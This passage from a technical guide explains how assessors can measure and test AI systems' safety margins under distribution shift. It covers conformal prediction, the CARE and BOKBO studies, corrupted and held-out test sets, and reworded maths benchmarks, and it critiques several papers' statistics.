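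m(s, a) = the smallest ‖a′ − a‖ over all failing actions a′.

If the nearest failing action is 0.10 away from the chosen one, an error of 0.05 is safe, but an error of 0.15 may cause a failure, depending on its direction. The same applies to the state of the system. A drone that passes 40 centimetres from a wall has a margin of 40 centimetres, and a position error of 30 centimetres towards the wall would leave it with 10.

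Tai studied a failure that ordinary robustness tests would miss. Many robot models output movements on a standard scale, and a settings file converts them into physical movements. If an engineer copies that file from a related project, the robot makes the wrong movements even though the model has not changed. Tai made this substitution in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In one group of tasks, the wrong file reduced successful replays from 28 to between 2 and 8, depending on the file. The table combines the results for three wrong files, each at four strengths. The size of the error is the average distance between the intended and actual movement, on the benchmark's own scale.

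| Average error in the movement | Replays | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 70 | 28.6% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 103 | 48.5% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 112 | 73.2% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 37 | 94.6% |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 14 | 92.9% |

If a use required 90% success, even the smallest errors in this table would be too large. An assessor could produce a similar table for any robot by adding errors of known size in a simulator, and use it to estimate the margin for the whole task. The assessor usually cannot measure m for each action of a working robot, because that would require knowing every action that fails. The replays also followed fixed movements, so the arm could not detect or correct errors. A robot that monitors its own movements might recover from some of these errors or make others worse.

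In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, an assessor can measure the margin as a number of mistakes instead of a distance. The assessor puts the system in a given state, makes it take n random actions, lets it continue normally, and records how much reward it loses on average. The margin is the largest n for which the loss stays within a tolerance. Suppose a warehouse robot loses 1% of its reward after two random actions, 4% after five and 30% after eight. With a tolerance of 5%, its margin is at least five actions and less than eight. This method needs a simulator but no list of failing actions. However, random errors partly cancel out, so the method may overstate the margin against a constant error like the one in Tai's experiment.

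### The Inference Headroom Ratio

One recent proposal tries to express the margin of any AI system as a single number, much like a factor of safety. Reinertsen (2026), in *Inference Headroom Ratio*, defines

IHR = C/(U + K),

where C is the system's capacity to reach stable conclusions, U is the uncertainty of its surroundings, and K is the burden of constraints such as infrequent retraining. A value well above 1 is supposed to mean that the system has capacity to spare. ("Headroom" here does not mean points above a pass mark.)

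All the evidence comes from simulations that contain no AI system. In the first, Reinertsen drew U and K at random, fixed C at 1, and calculated accuracy as

0.96 − 0.22U − 0.18K − 0.28UK + a small random error.

A run counted as a collapse if accuracy fell below 74%. Reinertsen found that the chance of collapse passed 50% at an IHR of about 1.19 and treated this as a critical threshold. The threshold follows from the chosen constants. For example, a U of 0.55 and a K of 0.29 give an IHR of 1.19, and the formula then gives an accuracy of 74.2%. If the cutoff for collapse had been 80%, the threshold would have been about 1.5.

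In another simulation, a controller raised C whenever the ratio fell, and the collapse rate dropped from 79.4% to 58.7%. The paper reports this as a reduction of 26.1 percentage points, but it is 20.7 points, or 26.1% of the original rate. The result also seems circular. The accuracy formula does not contain C, so raising C could not have improved accuracy. At the average IHR with the controller, 1.139, the collapse curve from the first simulation gives 58.6%, almost exactly the reported rate. The simulation apparently calculated collapse from the IHR itself, in which case raising the IHR was bound to reduce the collapse rate.

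Reinertsen acknowledges that methods for estimating C, U and K in real systems do not yet exist. Without them, an assessor cannot calculate the ratio and should not consider it when deciding whether to accept a system.

### Matching the measure to the situation

An assessor will often need more than one measure, each with its own requirement. Prune potential can't replace any of them, because it measures how much of a network can be removed rather than how much conditions can change. A calibrated error limit, covered in the next section, is useful when the system can decline to answer or give several possible answers.

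| Situation | Measure to use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use will closely match the test, but the test is small | Headroom in standard errors | Any shift |
| Someone may make tiny alterations to inputs, or a sensor adds slight noise | Certified accuracy at the relevant radius | Everyday changes such as brighter light |
| The same cases will occur in unknown proportions | Error limit divided by the upper bound on tested error | Cases absent from the test |
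| Known groups may become more or less common | Error rate of the worst group | Changes within a group |
| A small share of cases may be completely unfamiliar | Headroom, as a total variation budget | Anything beyond that share |
| A robot or vehicle may move inaccurately | Distance to a failing action or state, estimated in a simulator | Errors that the simulator does not reproduce |
| A new camera, language or type of user will change most inputs | Shifted score at several sizes of change | Changes that nobody thought to test |

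## Testing whether a calibrated error limit survives a shift

Some AI systems can respond cautiously when they are unsure. A classifier can list several possible answers instead of one, and a robot can decline to move. The developer can use labelled data to decide how cautious such a system should be. This produces a calibrated error limit, an error rate that the system is statistically guaranteed not to exceed while new data resemble the calibration data. The guarantee no longer applies when conditions change, but in experiments that deliberately changed them, the limit often held if the system's error rate had been well below it beforehand.

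### How calibration chooses a cut-off

The basic method is conformal prediction. Suppose an image classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its list of answers should contain the right one for at least 90% of images. The developer takes 19 images with known answers and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the right answer. With n images and an allowed error rate ε, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

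k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up = 20 × 0.9 = 18.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.80, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. For a new image with probabilities of 0.55 for lynx, 0.30 for cat and 0.10 for fox, it lists lynx and cat. The developer might let the system act when the list has one answer and refer the image to a person when it has more.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This holds for any classifier, though a poor one will produce long lists.

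Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error. In an invented example, a program flags doubtful sentences in medical summaries, and at most 15% of summaries may contain an unflagged false sentence. The developer tries several cut-offs on 99 labelled summaries and counts the failures at each one.

| Flag sentences with a support score up to | Failures in 99 summaries | (Failures + 1)/100 |
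|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 17 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7% |

The added 1 counts the next, unseen summary as a failure. The developer picks 0.7 because it produces the fewest flags of the cut-offs that stay within 15%. This kind of calibration therefore tends to produce a system that only just passes.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 19 images, the true share of lists that contain the right answer typically differs from 90% by six or seven points, compared with about one point with 999 images. A stricter method, Learn-Then-Test, accepts a cut-off only if the data show with high confidence, such as 95%, that its error rate is within the limit. The true error rate is therefore usually somewhat below the limit.

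### How far a shift can weaken the guarantee

Both methods assume that the new data are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning every order of the combined items is equally probable. Random draws from one unchanging population meet this condition, but data from a new hospital or camera usually do not.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give a bound on the damage. Coverage is the probability that the system catches what it should, such as the right answer or an approaching crash. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, then

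coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (n/(n + 1)) × (2d − d²).

With 25 calibration items and a limit of 5%, the miss rate is at most 14% when d is 0.05 and at most 23% when d is 0.1. If the developer fixes the cut-off before independent new data arrive, the total variation bound from the previous section is tighter, at 10% and 15%.

Neither bound helps much with a large shift. If a reader could always tell which of two hospitals a document came from, d would be 1, and the theorem would not rule out every error going unnoticed. The actual miss rate may still be low, but finding out requires a test.

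Feldman and colleagues ran such a test on a warning system for a simulated drone that flew among pillars. They recorded the drone's state at the moment of 25 crashes. The system warned when a new state was close to one of these and far from states in safe flights, with a cut-off meant to miss at most 5% of crashes. They then changed how often flights started on each side of the room, and this changed the pillars the drone hit. When a quarter or half of the calibration data came from flights starting on one side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every later mix of starting sides, although the theorem's upper bound was about 95% in the most extreme case. When the calibration data contained no crashes from flights starting on that side, the miss rate rose significantly as such flights became more common.

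### Shifts that headroom absorbed

CARE is a program that helps clinicians check summaries written by a language model. One of its checks looks for important sentences in the source document that the summary left out. A second language model scores each source sentence for importance and for the likelihood that the summary omitted it, and CARE shows the clinician the sentences that pass a cut-off on both scores. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 15% on the average share of important omissions that the program fails to show. They used Learn-Then-Test to choose cut-offs that would stay within this limit with 95% confidence. On new documents from the same dataset, the average miss rate ranged from 2.0% to 10.4% across datasets.

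They then moved the cut-offs between five datasets, which ranged from conversations with doctors to biomedical articles. The miss rate stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. Bedi and colleagues credit the headroom for this, but their results suggest it was only part of the reason. In 12 transfers, the borrowed cut-off missed fewer omissions than the dataset's own, so no headroom was needed. In the other eight, the miss rate rose by 0.5 to 5.2 points. If those datasets had started at exactly 15%, the same rises would have put all eight over the limit. In the transfer that failed, the miss rate rose by 5.2 points and the dataset had 4.7 points of headroom.

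CARE also flags false sentences in the summary, using conformal risk control with the same 15% limit. This part has a smaller margin below the limit on most of the datasets. When the researchers calibrated it on short documents and tested it on long ones, the failure rate on one hospital's discharge summaries was 17.5%, compared with 12.7% without the shift. A longer summary has more sentences that could be wrong. The other nine tests of this kind, some of which shifted from long documents to short ones, stayed within the limit.

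*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from simulated tests of a robot safety system, also called BOKBO. A small network predicts whether a proposed movement would make the robot arm press too hard on something, and the arm stays still if the predicted risk is above the cut-off. Without BOKBO, 8.6% of movements were unsafe. The researchers set a limit of 5% and repeated the random split into training, calibration and test data many times.

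| Test condition | Unsafe movements (median) | Repeats within the 5% limit | Decisions on which the robot acted (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Objects absent from calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| Noise above the calibrated range | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues write that the limit survived four shifts, but their table shows three shifts and the unshifted baseline. They also base "survived" on the median repeat. Under the three shifts, about one repeat in five exceeded 5% error, so a developer who calibrates only once could also end up above 5%.

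The last row concerns random noise that the system adds to a planned movement to generate alternatives. Calibration covered noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20. The median unsafe rate was 4.4% at 0.20, 5.4% at 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22 and 11.2% at 0.30. A straight line between the first two points crosses 5% at about 0.206, only about 3% above the highest calibrated level. The robot also acted more often than before, on 84% of decisions at a noise level of 0.25, so a low abstention rate did not show that the system was handling the extra noise. Singh and colleagues advise calibrating over a wider range of noise than the developer expects in use.

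The 5% guarantee is also weaker than the paper claims. The theorem is about the share of executed movements that are unsafe, but the calibration formula limits unsafe movements as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot stays still. If the robot moves on 78% of decisions, a limit of 5% of all decisions allows up to 6.4% of its movements to be unsafe. An assessor should ask whether a developer's limit is a share of all decisions or only of executed movements.

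### Shifts that broke the limit

Image classifiers that started with no margin above their target did worse. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, studied CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that classify images by matching them with text. They calibrated lists of answers on ImageNet to contain the right class 90% of the time, then tested them on four shifted datasets. With the smallest version of each model, coverage fell below 90% in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. It fell most on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong, to 82% for CLIP, 65% for OpenCLIP and 74% for SigLIP. Larger versions did better, but the best reached only 88% there.

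Coverage can also be close to the target on average but far lower for some classes. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes, average coverage was about 86%, but 10–12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and for the worst class the list never contained the right answer. Accuracy and confidence on ordinary photographs hardly predicted which classes would fail, so the developer could not have found them in advance from the original data. This problem can occur without any shift. On a dataset of car models, CLIP had 90% coverage overall and 18% for the worst class.

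BOKBO also had trouble with new kinds of failure. When its predictor was trained on seven tasks and tested on three others, the median unsafe rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. Singh and colleagues count the first two as successes, although both are above the 5% limit.

A limit may also fail because people disagree about what counts as an error. GPT-5 produced the labels used to calibrate CARE. On 15 conversation summaries, CARE missed 3.3% of important omissions according to GPT-5's labels, 6.7% according to one clinician's and 21.0% according to another's. The sample is small, but these differences show why the people who will rely on a system should check the labels used to set its error limit.

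A system's response to a warning can itself create a shift. In one of Feldman and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified drone crashed in 52% of flights. When it planned routes around states that the warning system flagged as dangerous, it still crashed in 32%, often at the corners of obstacles. The new routes led to crashes unlike those in the calibration data. Steering the drone back towards an earlier safe flight after a warning reduced crashes to 14%. An assessor should therefore test the system together with its response to warnings.

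### What extra headroom costs

A developer can leave a safety margin by calibrating to a stricter error limit than the use requires. Sharma and Dutta's results for the smallest CLIP model on sketches show how much this helps.

| Coverage target in calibration | Average coverage on sketches | Coverage of the worst class | Average number of answers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
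| 95% | 92.8% | – | 49.1 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 2% | 139.8 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 31% | 453.4 |

If an application requires 90% average coverage on sketches, calibrating to 95% is enough, but the lists become almost twice as long. A stricter target barely helps the worst class, for which even lists with nearly half of all the classes contain the right answer less than a third of the time.

To stay within the 15% limit, the program in CARE shows the clinician 26–29% of the source sentences for radiology reports and conversations, but 62–72% for the three datasets with longer documents, where the clinician still has to read most of the original. With BOKBO, the robot declined to act on 22% of decisions under the original conditions and on up to 31% under the three milder shifts. A developer who reports that a limit held should therefore also report how often the system abstained, or how much work it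 passed to people.

### Methods that adjust the cut-off

A developer can either leave a margin below the error limit in advance or change the cut-off to suit the new conditions. Each method requires some knowledge of the shift.

Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration input by its probability in use divided by its probability in the calibration data, so inputs that are more common in use count more. Suppose 9 of 99 calibration images show night scenes, but half the images in use will. Each night image gets a weight of 5.5 and each day image 0.55. The weighted set provides only about as much information as 33 equally weighted images, because the nine night images carry half the total weight. The developer must know or estimate these probability ratios, and the relation between input and answer must stay the same. If the calibration set has no night images at all, reweighting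 cannot help.

Online methods adjust the cut-off after each outcome. One common rule is

new ε = old ε + γ × (target error rate − error),

where "error" is 1 after a mistake and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.01, a mistake lowers ε by 0.9 points, which makes the system more cautious, and a correct result raises it by 0.1. The two balance when one result in ten is a mistake. The developer needs no model of the shift but must learn the right answer soon after each decision. A tuberculosis clinic that sends only flagged patients for laboratory tests would never learn about the cases it missed. The rule also controls only the long-run average, so many errors can occur just after a sudden change. (A later section covers monitoring in use.)

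Other methods use a batch of data from the new setting. The table shows how some of them did with the smallest CLIP model on sketches.

| Method | Data needed from the new setting | Average coverage | Worst class | Answers listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One cut-off per class, from the original data | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the old and new scores | Unlabelled images | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
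| One cut-off per class, from new data | Labels for every class | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT nearly restores average coverage without any labels, so it is a good choice if only the average matters. Using the model's own predictions as labels made coverage worse, averaging 61–71%, because the predictions were wrong for the classes that most needed correction. Only real labels improved the worst class's coverage much, and they are expensive. With a 90% target, a class needs at least nine labelled images before its cut-off can exclude anything. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage for the worst class was still only about 53%.

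Separate cut-offs work better when the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. With one cut-off per task, BOKBO kept the hardest task within the limit in 93% of repeats, compared with 71% for a shared cut-off. The robot acted on 74% of decisions with separate cut-offs and 80% with a shared one.

A developer can also calibrate on data harder than those expected in use. For CLIP, a cut-off calibrated on sketches gave 92% coverage on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, while a cut-off calibrated on those photographs gave 88% on sketches. The developer has to know in advance which data are harder, and in CARE it would have been difficult to guess which transfer would fail.

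If labelled data from the new setting are available, the assessor should first use them to test the existing cut-off unchanged. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a 5% limit requires 59 independent cases without a failure and a 15% limit requires 19, provided that each case is scored as either a pass or a fail. If the limit applies only to decisions that the system acts on, only those decisions count towards the total. If the cut-off fails this test, the developer can use the same cases to recalibrate it, but the assessor then needs new cases to check the result.

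## Building and running tests under distribution shift

A system that copes with one shift may fail under another, so an assessor has to decide which changes to test and how to produce them. They can collect a new version of the test set, alter its inputs in increasing amounts, hold out data from real places or groups, rewrite the questions, or search for inputs that make the system fail. They also have to choose a measure, because the system that scores highest under shift is often not the one whose score fell least.

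### The procedure

Suppose a health service wants to use tuberculosis software in mobile vans, and the developer tested it on adults with symptoms at one city hospital. The assessor would work in this order:

1. Write down the conditions of use, including who the patients are, which machines the vans carry and which mistakes matter most.
2. List the ways in which these conditions can differ from those of the test.
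3. Choose severities for each difference, such as the typical level, the worst level expected and one level beyond that.
4. Build a shifted set for each difference, and keep the unaltered items for comparison.
5. Fix the acceptance rule in writing before anyone sees a result.
6. Run the exact version that will go into use on every set, including the original test.
7. Report the score for each condition and severity as well as the average.

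The first four steps might produce a table like this one.

| Difference | In the test | In the vans | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with symptoms | All adults | New X-rays from two villages |
| Medical history | Few former patients | Up to a third former patients | Former patients as a separate group |
| Machine | One fixed machine | Two portable models | X-rays from each portable model |
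| Exposure | Correct | Sometimes too dark | Test images darkened by 10%, 20% and 30% |

Testing only the highest severity is risky, since Tai's robot arm sometimes failed with a small error and succeeded with a larger one.

The acceptance rule should state the measure, the minimum score on each set, the number of items, and how to count unusable outputs, such as X-rays that the software rejects. If the assessor makes these choices after seeing the results, someone can usually find a measure that makes the system look acceptable.

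Requiring a pass on every set will also reject some good systems. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent sets, its chance of passing all of them is 0.95^12, or about 54%. Larger sets reduce this problem. The rule can also allow one retest on new items, but the assessor should treat it as a repeated attempt.

If the system acts over time, the assessor must also decide when the change happens. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, separates static shifts, which stay the same throughout a run, from runtime interventions, which happen while the robot is working. Neither changes the task or the criterion for success. A robot might cope with a cup in an unusual place but fail if someone moves the cup after the robot has started reaching for it.

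### Known and unknown conditions

An automated vehicle system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, typically covering road types, speeds, weather, light and traffic. A lane-keeping system's domain might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 130 kilometres per hour. Writing the domain down gives the assessor a list of conditions to test. It also raises the question of what the vehicle does when it leaves the domain, for example when it starts to snow.

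The international standard ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken. For instance, a camera may work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers improve the design or narrow the domain, and then test the result. They look for unknown ones with long test drives, randomised simulations and analysis of what could mislead each sensor. No search can prove that it has found everything, so the aim is to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. (A later section works through a test of automatic braking.)

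Recorded data can also contain hazards that nobody has noticed. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) searched recordings of real traffic, most of which look harmless, partly because drivers avoid trouble early. Its program gives each road user a risk score based on features such as acceleration and time to collision. It then calculates a second score, assuming the road user had continued along the lane at a constant speed, and keeps the higher of the two. If a car brakes early for a cyclist, the recording looks safe, but the second score is high. The researchers held out the highest-scoring scenes as a shifted test set. This method can find only hazards that appear in the recordings and affect the chosen features.

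### Collecting the test again

The mildest shifted test repeats the original collection process with new inputs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test for ImageNet. The researchers collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 points lower. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

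To find out why, they split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

old error − new error = (old error − true error on the old distribution)
+ (true error on the old distribution − true error on the new distribution)
+ (true error on the new distribution − new error).

The gap between old and new scores combines overfitting to the old test, the difference between the two distributions, and sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point. The models with the highest original scores lost slightly less than the others, and the ranking hardly changed, whereas years of overfitting should have hurt the latest models most. (The next section covers the nearly linear relation between old and new scores.) The researchers could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount, but they concluded that the new images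 were probably harder.

In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers built three test sets from the same pool of new photographs. All the labels were correct, but the sets differed in how many workers had agreed that each image showed its class.

| Choice of images | Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
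| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked by the most workers | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images therefore changed the average score by about 14 points. This makes it more plausible that the Flickr images in Coleman and colleagues' study of speed contests, which came from the top search results, were easy. An assessor who collects a test set again should write down the selection rule and apply it to both sets. A second collection can show that a score depends on details of the original, but it doesn't test the system in fog, with new cameras or in other conditions that the original left out.

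### Altering inputs by degrees

An assessor who knows which conditions to expect can use software to simulate them on existing test items. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity. Because the underlying photographs and the correct answers stay the same, any change in the score comes from the corruption.

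Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an older network. For a corruption c, they add up the network's error rates over the five severities s and divide by AlexNet's total:

corruption error = Σ E(s, c)/Σ E_AlexNet(s, c).

They also calculate a relative version, which subtracts each network's ordinary error first:

relative corruption error = Σ (E(s, c) − E_ordinary)/Σ (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet, ordinary).

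The table shows averages over the 15 corruptions, as percentages of AlexNet's values.

| Network | Ordinary error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, mostly because it was more accurate on images in general. Corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 scored worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary images but better on corrupted ones, so a buyer who compared only ordinary scores would have chosen the weaker network for bad weather.

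Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested whether a network's answer stays the same while an image changes gradually. When they slowly changed the scale of an image, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. This test needs no labels, so an assessor can run it on raw data from where the system is used. But a system can do well on it by giving the same wrong answer every time. Adding batch normalisation to the network VGG-19 made it more accurate on corrupted images but less consistent on gradually changing ones.

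Simulated corruptions may not match real ones. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and it may change people's behavior as well as the image. Robustness to simulated changes does not always carry over to real shifts, so the assessor should collect at least a small set of real examples and check that the simulated set gives a similar score.

### Holding out real places, times or groups

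Real shifts change many things at once. An assessor can capture these combined changes by testing a system on data from a hospital, period or group of users that the developer did not use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets of this kind, and the table shows five of them. The comparison score is the researchers' estimate of how the same type of model performs without the shift.

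| Task | Shifted test | Comparison score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments | The worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | New regions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing program code | New projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

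The model for toxic comments would pass a 90% requirement on average, but its accuracy for the worst group was 56.0%, little better than chance. Training for the worst group, a form of the distributionally robust optimisation described earlier, raised that figure to 70.0%. The same method did not help on the tumour images.

A lower score on new data can mean that the data are harder for any model. For example, wheat heads are difficult to count where plants grow close together. Koh and colleagues controlled for this by training a second model on a mixture that included images from the new regions, then running both models on the same test. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so most of the shortfall must come from the shift. The cause of a low score doesn't affect whether to accept the model, but it does affect how to fix it, since training on local data helps only if the shift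 caused the low score.

A held-out test can also provide less information than its number of items suggests. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the tumour test's 85,054 images come from ten tissue slides at one hospital. If answers for images from the same slide have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the effective number of items gives about 100. An assessor would learn more from a second new hospital than from another 85,000 images from the first. Results on the new hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs of the same recipe.

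The large drops in WILDS are not representative of real shifts, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which the score fell a lot and left out others in which it hardly fell, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. Their models are also old. However, *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found the same type of problem in software that detects AI-written text. An ordinary language model trained for the task matched or beat specialised detectors on the benchmark it was trained on, but did worse on new topics and on other benchmarks. Training on several benchmarks together did not fully solve this.

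If no new data are available, the assessor can sometimes split existing data so that the unusual cases are in the test set. The developer must then train a new model without those cases, so the result applies to the training method, not the finished system.

### Renewing and rewriting questions for language models

A language model may have seen a public benchmark during training. To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a new version of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote 2,108 problems without help from a language model, and 1,205 remained after checks on correctness and difficulty.

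To check that the new problems were not simply harder, as the new ImageNet images may have been, the researchers asked 14 people to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from the new set. Two language models that did not have GSM8K in their training data also did about equally well on both. Because the sets appeared similarly difficult, a lower score on the new one suggests that a model had memorised questions. Some models lost up to 8 points, while the best models of the time lost little or nothing. Top scores on GSM8K had already passed 95% by June 2024, so the method is now more useful than the results.

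Templates can produce new test problems faster than writing each one by hand. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions. One model's scores on the best and worst of the 50 sets of 100 questions differed by more than 12 points, which the paper took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points on 100 questions, so if its errors were independent, its best and worst scores across 50 sets would differ by about 18 points by chance.

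A reanalysis weakened the main result as well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the same models again. Fifty versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, so they gave each problem i its own difficulty:

log(p/(1 − p)) = aᵢ + b × V.

Here p is the chance of a right answer, aᵢ depends on the problem, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. If b is below zero, the new versions are harder for the model. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats the researchers tried.

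They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. To control for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem with 44 and 58 has a total of 3.4, and adding a digit to each number raises it to 5.4. Including this total in the statistical model removed half of the remaining significant effects. The reanalysis shows that an assessor who intends to change one feature of a test should check that nothing else has changed. It does not prove that the other language models were robust, because a drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original problems.

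The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic*, up to 65%, came from adding irrelevant information to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Later models seem less affected by distracting context. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied several types of change to the same 100 problems. Distracting context made accuracy collapse only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models mostly handled changes of format and wording. Harder changes still reveal weaknesses. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrote problems so that their meaning changed, and tested models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and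 GPT-5 models from 2025. Accuracy fell most when these rewrites were combined with other changes. An assessor should therefore test some combinations as well as single changes. Four conditions at three levels each make 81 combinations, so it is practical to begin with those that are common in use.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) alters olympiad problems by rephrasing them, renaming variables, moving the same mathematics to a different subject, or adding typos and distracting facts. It gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on the altered problems, but these do not establish how common such failures are.

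Rewritten questions show whether a model depends on the wording or numbers of a known problem, but much less about how it handles requests unlike any in the benchmark. Real users leave out information, change their minds and ask for things the benchmark's designers never considered, so the assessor also needs a sample of real requests.

### Searching for the worst case

A sample of altered inputs shows how a system does on average, but someone who wants the system to fail will look for the alterations it handles worst. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the two quantities as

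average-case score = average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y),
worst-case score = smallest P(f(x + δ) = y) over all changes with ‖δ‖ < b,

where f is the classifier, x an input, y its right answer and b a limit on the size of the change. In the worst case, the attacker can choose a different δ for every input.

A model's average accuracy on reworded questions can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions it answers correctly in every rewording tried. Suppose a language model answers 95% of harmlessly reworded questions correctly, and a program tries 20 rewordings of each question. If the errors are independent, the model gets all 20 right for only 0.95^20, or 36%, of the questions. If it always fails on the same 5% of questions, it gets all 20 right for 95% of them. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so measuring worst-case accuracy as well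 helps distinguish them.

Attack programs for images usually use the network's calculations to find a change that causes an error. For text, a program can try many rewrites and keep those that cause errors. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) automates this search for the numbers in arithmetic problems. It also cites earlier work in which small changes in phrasing lowered accuracy by up to 42.1% in some cases and raised it by up to 35.3% in others. A search that keeps only the failures would miss the improvements, so its results can't be used to estimate the average effect of rewording.

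Some failures that a search finds will be chance errors, because many language models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. The assessor should run each failing input several more times, and then test new inputs of the same type. Even a reproducible failure gives little indication of how often users will encounter it. A search that finds no failures does not show that there are none.

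### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

An assessor can judge a system by its score under shift or by how far its score fell. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, 2026) compared these two approaches for models that predict how road users will move. They split about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in three ways, each time holding out one kind of scene, which was either scenes with many irrelevant road users, scenes with high risk or scenes with unusual road layouts. They trained each model on the remaining scenes and tested it on the held-out ones.

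For each type of error, they calculated two ratios:

quality = error of a naive model/error of the model,
stability = the model's own error with an ordinary random split/its error with the shifted split.

The naive model uses only a vehicle's past movement, with no map or information about other road users. Each score combines the results on familiar and held-out scenes and averages several types of error. Higher is better for both. The table averages the scores over the three shifts.

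| Model | Quality | Quality rank | Stability | Stability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 2 | 0.84 | 5 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 3 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 4 | 0.97 | 3 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 5 | 1.03 | 1 |

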